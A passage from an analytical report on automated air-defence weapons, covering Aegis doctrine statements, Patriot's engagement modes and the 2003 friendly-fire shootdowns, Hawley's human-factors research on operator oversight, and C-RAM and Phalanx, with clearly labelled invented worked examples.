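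The score measures only whether a track is real, so a friendly jet that the radar detects clearly gets an excellent score. Prengaman and colleagues treat fire on friendly forces as a separate danger that requires automatic identification, and they acknowledge that a wrong automatic decision leaves "little or no time for intervention".

### Two invented statements and three tracks

The following statements are invented, and so are all their numbers.

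- **Statement A:** If an air track is unknown or hostile, gives no friendly IFF reply, flies below 100 m, is faster than 250 m/s, will pass within 2 km of the ship and is less than 25 km away, then fire two missiles at it under Auto-Special.
- **Statement B:** If an air track is unknown or hostile, gives no friendly IFF reply, flies above 50 m, is faster than 150 m/s, will pass within 10 km of the ship and is less than 60 km away, then prepare an engagement under Auto SM.

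Statement A covers sea-skimming missiles, and Statement B covers aircraft. Three unknown tracks approach, and none answers IFF. The ship's radar antenna is 15 m above the water, and the horizon formula gives the distance at which each track first comes into view.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it really is | Enemy missile | Enemy jet | Friendly jet with a dead transponder |
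| Altitude | 5 m | 80 m | 40 m |
| Speed | 300 m/s | 280 m/s | 260 m/s |
| Will pass the ship at | 0 km | 1 km | 1 km |
| Comes into view at | 25 km | 53 km | 42 km |
| Meets statement B | Never | From 53 km | Never |
| Meets statement A | From 25 km | From 25 km | From 25 km |

Track 1 is the kind of threat statement A was written for. It meets every condition as soon as the radar has a firm track, and the computer fires about five seconds after the missile crosses the horizon, without any action by the crew.

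On track 2 the statements overlap. The track meets B at 53 km, so the computer prepares a shot and waits for a person. Suppose the operator isn't sure what the track is and holds fire. After 99 seconds the jet reaches 25 km and also meets A, under which the computer fires without waiting. The example needs a rule for which response takes priority. If the more automatic one does, the ship fires on a track that the operator had deliberately chosen not to engage. The operator would have gone from in the loop at 26 km to on the loop at 24 km without anyone changing a setting. If the more cautious response takes priority, the ship holds its fire, but it would also wait for an operator when a missile came in at 60 m. The crew could remove the overlap by lowering the ceiling of A to 50 m or ending B at 25 km, but it would still be choosing between the same two responses.

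Track 3 is a harmless jet that meets every condition of A. Its pilot may be flying low to avoid enemy radar, and the ship may lie between the jet and its carrier. The jet is visible for 65 seconds before it reaches 25 km, which may be long enough for a controller to recognise it. But it is too low for B, so no statement alerts the crew to it. At 25 km the computer fires two missiles at it. If the jet had been flying at 3,000 m, it would have met only B, and a person would have had to approve the shot.

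The board could add a minimum speed of 290 m/s to A, which would spare the jet and still catch the missile on track 1, but would let a missile at 270 m/s through. A ceiling of 20 m would also spare the jet, but would leave higher-flying missiles to the operators. Limiting A to the bearings of the enemy coast would protect friendly aircraft coming from other directions. The board could also require a hostile identity instead of an unknown one, but the crew or its software would then have to label track 1 as hostile within seconds of detecting it. That change might be compulsory under weapons tight, because A as written fires on unknown tracks.

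Testing in theatre would probably not have revealed the problem with track 3, because few friendly jets fly toward a warship at 40 m with a dead transponder in peacetime.

### Whose intent the automation carries

Scharre contrasts Aegis doctrine statements with Patriot as the Army operated it in 2003. Patriot crews could choose among a few modes, but designers and testers had written the rules for those modes years earlier, and the operators may not have fully understood the thinking behind them. On an Aegis ship, the people who will fight the ship write its rules for a particular deployment. In Scharre's terms, Patriot's automation largely replaced its users' decisions, while Aegis automation captures them. The captain who approves the rules also tends to be experienced. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three other Aegis ships, before he took command of the Ramage.

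The Navy's manual specification has engineers describe the system's limits and leaves the doctrine to the ship's officers. But the systems still reflect much of their designers' judgement. On the Ship Self-Defense System, officers can choose "Normal" or "Sensitive", and the software converts that choice to a fixed threshold that the officers did not set. Aegis crews likewise can set conditions only on properties that the software can test, so a captain who wanted to spare any aircraft "flying as if damaged" would have to express that in speeds, altitudes and headings.

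A statement also captures the captain's intent only if the captain can predict what it will do. Montgomery's interviews with people who had operated Aegis suggest that this is hard. She traces much of their distrust of automatic firing to a poor understanding of how statements interact in the system, and to the radar's tendency to miss real objects and report ones that don't exist. Her paper doesn't measure how common that distrust is. From an engineering perspective, Schmid and colleagues similarly write that it is "not a trivial exercise" to know what such a system will do if left alone.

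The Navy's frequent updates to its combat systems add to the difficulty. Filipoff argues in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that these updates make it harder for crews to keep their skills current and that scripted training can hide a decline in technical competence. A captain can approve a statement based on its behavior in tests, but an update that changes how the system classifies or follows tracks may change which tracks meet the statement's conditions. The crew would then have to test the statement again even though its wording was the same.

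## Patriot's automatic and semiautomatic modes and the 2003 shootdowns

Patriot crews have less to set than Aegis crews, and Patriot's software identifies the type of object each track represents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. In both shootdowns, the crews believed they were facing an incoming missile because their displays showed one.

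### The control station and the battalion

The basic Patriot unit is the battery, which has one radar and up to eight launchers. Its crew fights from the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the station is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. Two of them, the tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant, sit at consoles from which they can run an engagement. A third soldier handles communications.

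Batteries fight as part of a battalion, which normally had six in 1987. The battalion directs them from a similar shelter, the information and coordination central, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at the consoles. Data and voice links connect it to the batteries and to a brigade or an Air Force control centre above. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, the tactical directors at battalion and brigade use one voice circuit to identify tracks, while their assistants use another for engagements.

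### Engagement mode and identification mode

Patriot has two pairs of modes with similar names. In the semiautomatic engagement mode, the operators pick the target and fire, while in the automatic mode the system does both unless they override it.

The identification mode, which is either automatic or manual, determines whether the computer or an operator labels a track before the engagement step. The 1987 manual lists six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The identification and engagement modes combine in four ways.

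| | Manual identification | Automatic identification |
|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic engagement | A person labels the track and a person fires | The computer labels the track and a person fires |
| Automatic engagement | A person labels the track and the computer fires | The computer labels the track and fires, unless someone stops it |

The top right cell can be less safe than it looks. A person has to fire, but if that person always accepts the computer's label, the only difference from the cell below is a short delay. The bottom left cell may involve more human judgement even though the computer fires, because a person must first decide that the track is hostile.

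Patriot operators set the engagement mode, but they follow their unit's standing procedures, so the commander has in effect chosen the mode before the crew's shift begins.

Neither setting covers classification, which determines what an object is rather than whose it is. Patriot's computer classifies a track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions) based on how it flies and other characteristics. In 2003, classification mattered more than either mode.

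### Why missiles and aircraft get different treatment

Short-range ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that crews need the automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in each one. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and his essay is partly a memoir. Aircraft usually leave more time and are harder to tell apart, so crews normally engage them in semiautomatic mode.

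A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s against nuclear missiles. Once an officer authorized Safeguard to start, the computer ran the battle. That suited a system that would fire only in a nuclear war, at objects on the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and other traffic, where its computer is more likely to misclassify a track. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the mode.

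Practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley had heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down, and he thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2003, batteries could run in an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles.

Separating missiles from aircraft in this way makes sense only if the computer classifies them correctly. An aircraft that it mistakes for a missile loses the protection of the rules for aircraft. In Iraq, this was the main way a Patriot crew could shoot down a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot units there were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned role against aircraft.

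The crew had little influence over the classification because the criteria were in the software. Hawley writes that the automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could adjust the engagement logic. Unlike an Aegis captain, a Patriot crew that worried about descending aircraft could not add a condition and had to catch each case as it came up, for instance with an engage hold.

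### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The most detailed public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

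The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Ministry of Defence's summary does not give the battery's engagement mode. It describes the battery as "autonomous", but only because of its poor contact with its battalion. Its statement that the crew "launched the missile" fits semiautomatic mode better. However, the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic", and Hawley's account of what happened next implies that some batteries were in automatic mode, so the public record doesn't settle the point.

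The sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The British board gives about one minute to decide whether to engage. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different periods, such as the whole approach and the last part of it. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a crew can make a radio call in a minute but hardly in ten seconds.

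Several pieces of information that could have saved the Tornado did not reach the crew:

- The Tornado's transponder was faulty. It had passed a ground check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The likeliest cause was a failed power supply, and some such failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used.
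- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they saw little of the wider air picture, on which the Tornado might have stood out as a friendly aircraft without working IFF.
- The people who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire. The Tornado flew at the published speed and height.

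The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The codes could have saved the aircraft if the power failure affected only Mode 4, but not if it disabled the whole transponder, because the Tornado would then not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The board also criticised the classification criteria. Engineers had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It added that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's threats or on recognising false alarms.

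According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. No one was disciplined. The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

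### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. There is little public information about the incident. The Defense Science Board covers it in one sentence, which says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter first. Neither source gives the battery's modes or says how its computer classified the aircraft.

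The modes matter less here because the battery launched nothing. The pilot acted without knowing that the radar was friendly. A pilot who learns that a missile radar is tracking the aircraft has reason to fear a launch, and pilots have a right of self-defence just as batteries do. Switching the battery to semiautomatic mode would not have helped, since the radar would still have tracked the F-16. Better information about where the friendly batteries were, or a way for the pilot to recognise their radars, might have helped.

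When Central Command first acknowledged that a Patriot had probably shot down the F/A-18, CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counted it as the third known time a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. That total appears to include the F-16 incident. The Defense Science Board's sentence describes a mistake about the Patriot battery but leaves unclear whether the battery also made one.

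### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot missile killed the pilot of one of them, Lieutenant Nathan White, near Karbala in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, because no launcher was ready. Hawley describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first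 available launcher fired. It fired a PAC-3, a newer interceptor that steers itself with its own seeker as it nears the target. With no missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

The logic is easy to set out. Let C mean that the computer holds a track it classifies as a ballistic missile, R that a launcher is ready, and H that an operator gives the command to fire. The battery launches when

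- C and R and H are all true, in semiautomatic mode;
- C and R are both true, in automatic mode.

When a battery is on standby, R is false and it can't fire in either mode. In semiautomatic mode, the director's order would have made R true, but the crew would still have had to decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, C was already true, so the order met the last condition for a launch. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

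Central Command gave a different version in a summary, which the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the day after its release. According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected what it took to be a missile heading for itself and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the battalion ordered two missiles launched.

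The versions disagree on what the battalion ordered. Hawley says it ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready, which led to firing because the batteries were already in automatic. The versions may still be compatible, because a short summary could easily describe an order with that effect as a launch order. Hawley's explanation is plausible and specific, and he is well placed to know. He led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, and his team read the investigators' documents, some of them classified. But he published this account fourteen years after the event, and no other public source confirms it.

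They also disagree on whether the computer was tracking a real jet or a false track. If it misclassified a real jet, better criteria or a working IFF query could have saved the pilot. If it was following a false track, there would have been no aircraft at that point to answer an IFF query, and the lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm the computer's classification. The remedy would then have to be a better way of recognising false tracks.

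How much the second battery's report adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a track being a real missile start at 1 to 4,000, and that a report from a battery multiplies them by 100. After one report the odds are 1 to 40, a probability of about 2%. A second, independent report raises them to 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. But if the same interference, or the same jet on the same path, misled both batteries, the second report adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 2%. The operators treated agreement between two Patriot batteries as strong evidence, although both ran the same kind of software on the same kind of radar.

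An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch, when the board thought the evidence against the track was good enough to do so. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

In 2003 the Army sent Patriot to defend against ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board called its performance a substantial success. The Board reported that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or by the Board's figures roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

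Let S be the number of friendly flights, f the chance that a flight ends with a Patriot shooting at it, and M the number of enemy missiles that the batteries fire on. The expected number of mistaken engagements is fS, and their share of all engagements is

fS / (fS + M).

With two mistakes in 41,000 flights, f is about 0.005%, or one in 20,500. Yet two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. In the next table, f and the nine missiles stay fixed and only the number of friendly flights changes.

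| Friendly flights | Expected mistaken engagements | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 4,100 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 410 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The same battery with the same software would look almost faultless in a war with few friendly aircraft. As with the tests of Aegis doctrine, a clean record is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next war unless the air traffic is similar.

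The Board also counted observations. Up to 40 American batteries and 22 from other countries took part, and any of them might see a given flight. If every flight had passed each of 60 batteries once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, which matches the Board's estimate of "in the millions". Two mistakes would then be an error rate of about one in 1.2 million. For a 95% chance of getting through a war of this size without a mistake, the expected number of mistakes would have to fall from 2 to about 0.05, since e^(−0.05) is about 0.95. The error rate would have to be about 40 times lower, or about one in 48 million observations.

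These figures are rough. Many flights never came near most batteries, so the true number of observations was lower and the error rate per observation higher. The rate is also uncertain because it rests on only two shootdowns, which would be compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.25 to 7 per war.

Errors weren't spread evenly over the flights either. The Tornado was at risk because its transponder was dead and it was descending on a path that matched the missile criteria. Suppose, using invented rates, that one flight in 1,000 has a transponder fault its crew doesn't know about, and that one in 50 at some point flies towards a battery on a matching path. If the two are independent, one flight in 50,000 meets both conditions, or about 0.8 flights in a war of 41,000 flights. Tightening the criteria so that only one flight in 500 matched them would reduce this to 0.08, as would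 finding nine-tenths of the transponder faults before the aircraft returned. Neither change would depend on a crew's actions in the last seconds before an engagement.

The Board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, the air defence systems did not share a common picture. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked the links and software to routinely exchange and match their tracks, though many people assumed they did so, and a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's protocols, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the war in Iraq involved nine missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended a repaired IFF system, safe return corridors for aircraft, and a protocol that gave operators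 more oversight and control.

### Hawley on supervising automation

After investigators had established what the crews did, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence commander, asked the Army Research Laboratory in 2004 why the crews had been so ready to do it. He described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and wanted to know how to make them vigilant at the right time. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the investigation reports, interviewing people at the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, and watching crews train.

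They traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. Nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were or tested whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information was not included in training or procedures. The Army's culture also encouraged crews to trust the system without question. They called the result "automation misuse", meaning that operators relied on the machine more than its reliability justified.

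Training made matters worse. The Army's board of inquiry had criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and thought Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Crews learned to run an engagement much as they learned to set up the equipment, as a routine to complete correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions in the control station and at battalion.

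Hawley argues more broadly that supervising an automatic system is a different and often harder job than operating a manual one. An operator who fires every shot stays familiar with the tracks, while a supervisor has little to do for long periods, then has seconds to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening and step in. People are poor at staying alert while nothing happens, and slow to understand a situation they have not been handling. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare Patriot operators to nuclear plant operators, who also wait for a rare event that demands a fast and precise response. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the official policy on human control requires.

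His evidence is mostly case studies. There were two shootdowns and no comparison group of well-trained crews in the same position, so the study can't show how many shootdowns better training would have prevented. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have fired even with better training, because their display showed a missile coming straight at them, they had no IFF reply, and they couldn't see the wider picture. After an accident, it is also easy to see every earlier event as leading up to it.

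Hawley had described the problem before the shootdowns, in a 1992 working paper that he later published with two colleagues as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A warrant officer on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted in it everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley claims less, saying that his field can predict the kinds of error well, but not their timing or number. Similar errors appeared again in tests. In 2005 and 2006 his team followed a unit as it trained for and took part in a trial of new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, and during the trial mistaken engagements of friends, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". The unit was badly prepared, however, so the trial is weaker evidence about the new software.

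Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. In a large missile attack, operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed, and he regards too little trust in the machine as a fault too. His remedies concern the people and organisations around it:

- Crews should learn from experience when the system is reliable and when to check it, starting from the assumption that it can be wrong.
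- Training should give operators difficult and ambiguous cases, with feedback, over a long time. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, develop this proposal at length.
- The Army should keep operators in the same job for long enough to become expert, which he says takes several years even to reach a competent middle level.
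- Engineers should test the crew and the machine together while they can still change the design. On Patriot, reviewers often set human errors aside as training problems to solve later, and for the most part nobody did.

This is in some tension with the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control. Giving operators more decisions helps only if they have the time and skill to make them well. If the ten-second figure for the Tornado is right, a crew with full control but the same training and isolated battery would probably still have fired. Hawley's proposals take longer to carry out than a software change and are easier to put off.

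### What the Army changed

The first change after the F/A-18 shootdown came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire. It withdrew the units' authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This removed the risk of another mistaken shot by a battery acting on its own, but an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, and the batteries did not launch again. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

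The Army then replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The difference is clearest in the F/A-18 case. "Bring your launchers to ready" is a natural order when preparing to fire, and nothing in the order indicated that it would remove the last barrier to a launch. Consenting to an engagement has only one meaning. In the notation above, Weapon Safe makes H a separate condition again, instead of having R serve as both.

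The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot. It no longer thought that two people in a truck could fight an air battle alone, so it tried out a larger battalion command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship. When the Army tested the new post in 2006, it was still unclear whether a larger team further back could decide within seconds.

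Training changed less. Instructors began using scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the system's classification of a track. Units could acquire extra simulators. But in 2011 Hawley reported that the Army had bought equipment without adopting the teaching method he thought more important, and that it still moved operators on too soon. He quoted the Pentagon's director of testing, who had found that Patriot now needed more expertise than the Army's training standard required. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

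The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. With these measures, the Tornado's crew would have learned of the fault in time to use the procedures for flying without IFF.

### Patriot's modes since 2022

All the evidence above predates the war in Ukraine, where crews have used Patriot since 2023. The investigations concern 2003, and Hawley's latest account ends in January 2017, so they don't show which engagement mode crews have used in Ukraine or in other recent fighting. Official reports of Patriot intercepts don't show this either, since crews can intercept missiles in both modes. The Army's 2020 air defence manual describes the automatic mode and the engage hold that checks it, so the mode was still part of US doctrine shortly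 before the war. The manual doesn't show how often crews select the mode or for which targets.

At the 2003 error rate, the formula above gives an expected 0.002 mistaken engagements for a raid of 50 missiles with 50 friendly flights in the area, so automatic mode would carry little risk to friendly aircraft during the raid. That assumes the error rate stays the same, but an attack that mixes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones with defending fighters gives the software more kinds of object to confuse than it had in Iraq. In 2005, the Defense Science Board wrote that future wars would probably require Patriot to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time.

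## C-RAM and the Phalanx gun

In 2003, Patriot's computer misidentified aircraft as missiles. C-RAM mostly targets shells, which have nobody aboard, but it has less time than Patriot, so its operators may fire without asking a higher headquarters. The type of target, the gun's short range and its ammunition are meant to keep mistakes rare and limit the harm they do.

### Sensing, warning and intercepting

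The Army assembled C-RAM quickly. According to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011), a handbook entry, the headquarters in Iraq asked for protection against rockets and mortars, and the military approved the request in September 2004. By April 2005 the Army had finished testing a system made from equipment it already had and two commercial products. The handbook lists seven functions, which a technician at Balad, a base in Iraq, reduced to three in DVIDS's *Big guns protect Balad*: sensing an attack, warning people nearby and intercepting the shell.

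C-RAM uses several radars to detect incoming fire. The smallest covers all directions out to about 7.5 km and estimates where a shell came from and where it will land, according to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022). Command software combines the radars' reports into tracks and sends them to the alarms and the gun. The alarms normally sound only in the threatened part of the base.

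The gun is a Phalanx on a trailer, with its own search and tracking radars and an infrared camera. It fires 20 mm rounds from six barrels at up to 4,500 a minute. At that rate, a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds.

### Twelve seconds

Consider again a mortar bomb fired at 45 degrees from 3 km away, which without air resistance stays in the air for 24.7 seconds. Suppose that the gun stands where the bomb will land. With τ seconds left before impact, the bomb's horizontal distance and its height in metres are

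x = 121τ and h = 121τ − 4.9τ²,

and its distance from the gun is √(x² + h²). NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives the explosive round used on land an effective range of about 2,000 m against mortar bombs, and a flight time to that range of 3.69 seconds. The remaining assumptions are invented. The radars need 5 seconds to form a firm track, the gun must hit the bomb at least 500 m away, and it fires a burst of 300 rounds lasting 4 seconds.

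| Seconds after the mortar fires | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | The radars have a firm track and a predicted point of impact |
| 5.6 | A round fired now would meet the bomb at 2,000 m |
| 9.3 | The bomb comes within 2,000 m |
| 16.7 | Last moment to begin a full burst |
| 21.6 | The bomb is 500 m away |
| 24.7 | Impact |

The crew has about 12 seconds after getting a firm track to begin a full burst. Sending a request from the battery through its battalion to a sector commander and getting an answer takes four messages. If each took 3 seconds, the messages would use up all 12 seconds and leave the commander no time to think. If the request took 20 seconds by voice, the figure used earlier for Patriot and other batteries, the answer would arrive 25 seconds after the mortar fired, just after the bomb had landed. Mortar crews also tend to fire several bombs in quick succession.

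A soldier at the console could approve a shot in 2 or 3 seconds, well within the time available. But a rocket on a flatter path that averages 300 m/s from 4 km away lands after about 13 seconds, and under the same assumptions the crew would have less than 2 seconds to decide.

### Authority at the lowest level

For this reason, paragraph 4-58 of the U.S. Army's 2020 air defence manual generally exempts C-RAM and Avenger from the usual chain of approval and passes authority to fire to the lowest level. The rules of engagement, the weapons control status and fire control orders limit that authority.

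Fire control orders are a surprising entry because an order to engage a particular mortar bomb would nearly always arrive too late. An order to hold fire can still be useful, for example when a headquarters expects further attacks and sees a helicopter approaching the base.

The paragraph doesn't specify which level is the lowest, or whether the gun must wait for one of the crew to consent.

As with ballistic missiles, the choice between weapons tight and weapons free matters little for shells, because few of them stay unidentified.

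### What the operator does

Public accounts disagree about whether a person approves each burst. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012), an Army article about instructors in training, describes the system identifying incoming munitions "with a human operator certifying the target", after which the alarm sounds and the gun fires. The U.S. Army's *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*, about crews at a large base in Iraq, also says an incoming mortar round has to be confirmed.

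Other descriptions leave the person out or make their involvement optional. According to NavWeaps, C-RAM itself authorizes the gun to fire once it has detected a shell. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the Phalanx family as firing "either autonomously or under manual command". *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation by the manufacturer, Raytheon, offers the land gun with "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation".

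These accounts are compatible if the gun has several modes and crews in Iraq used one that needed a person. That is the likelier reading, because the two Army articles describe units at work, while Martin and Defense Industry Daily describe what the equipment can do. But the Army articles are publicity, and "certifying" is ambiguous. It could mean consenting to the shot, or only confirming that the track is a real shell while the gun continues the engagement automatically. The two meanings differ in whether the gun fires if the operator does nothing, and these sources don't settle that.

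The accounts also differ on who sounds the alarm. According to Defense Industry Daily, the software does. Lawrence (2009), in *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*, describes a private on a night shift who acquired and tracked the rockets within seconds and then sounded the general alarm himself. His shifts had been silent for the previous six months. He reacted quickly, but Hawley's research on Patriot found that such long waits are hard for people who supervise automatic systems.

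### What replaces a decision on each shot

Even if a crew certifies every target, it can check very little in two seconds, so most of the protection for friendly aircraft has to come from features of the system that people decided on beforehand.

The first is the shell's path. An unpowered object in free flight falls below its initial straight line by ½gt², which is 5 m after one second, 20 m after two and 44 m after three. An aircraft in steady flight stays on the line. A radar that measures position to within a few metres can tell the two apart in two or three seconds. To imitate a shell, a pilot would have to push over into a nearly weightless dive. Identification by trajectory also doesn't require a working transponder, and a transponder failure contributed to the deaths of the British Tornado's crew.

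The system also narrows its targets by predicted point of impact. According to the 2022 manual, the gun's radar begins to track a shell for firing only once the system has determined that it threatens the defended area. This also keeps the gun from firing at the base's own outgoing artillery shells, which land elsewhere. Small errors in measured speed matter because range grows with the square of speed. A 1% error moves the predicted impact of a bomb fired from 3 km by about 60 m, so the system has to allow a margin around the base.

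The gun's 2,000 m reach covers about 12.6 km², an area that pilots can learn to avoid, though many bases with C-RAM also have a runway or helicopter pads. Even when the gun correctly identifies a shell by its trajectory, an aircraft that crosses the line of fire is in danger. Martin lists programmable sectors in which the gun won't engage, and the Army relies on early warning and an airspace plan to keep aircraft clear.

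Finally, the ammunition limits the harm from rounds that miss. The land gun fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, at a certain altitude according to Kenney. Martin claims that they eliminate collateral damage, but this is a seller's claim and overstates what self-destruction can do. If one round in a hundred failed to explode, a burst of 300 would drop three unexploded rounds on the base or its neighbours. However, a burst at a false track over clear airspace does little harm, so commanders can accept more false alarms than they could with Patriot.

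These protections depend on the target being a shell. The gun can also shoot at other targets, and Martin's list of test targets includes jets, helicopters and small boats. Paragraph 4-58 also lists small, slow drones among the threats too urgent for the usual chain of approval. A drone flies under power, so its path doesn't distinguish it from a friendly drone or a light aircraft, and the crew needs IFF, the camera or restricted airspace to tell them apart. But a drone flying at 50 m/s takes 40 seconds to cover the last 2,000 m, which gives an operator more time to look than a shell does.

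### The Phalanx at sea

The Navy has used Phalanx on its ships since 1980. In the Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) writes that the Navy created such weapons for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". In automatic control, the version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 m and engages at about 3,600 m, according to NavWeaps. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers 3,600 m in 12 seconds, and one at 850 m/s in about 4. The naval gun fires solid metal rounds that don't destroy themselves. It also engages powered targets, so it can't use the free-fall test that protects aircraft near C-RAM.

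Three incidents show what the choice of mode can and can't do.

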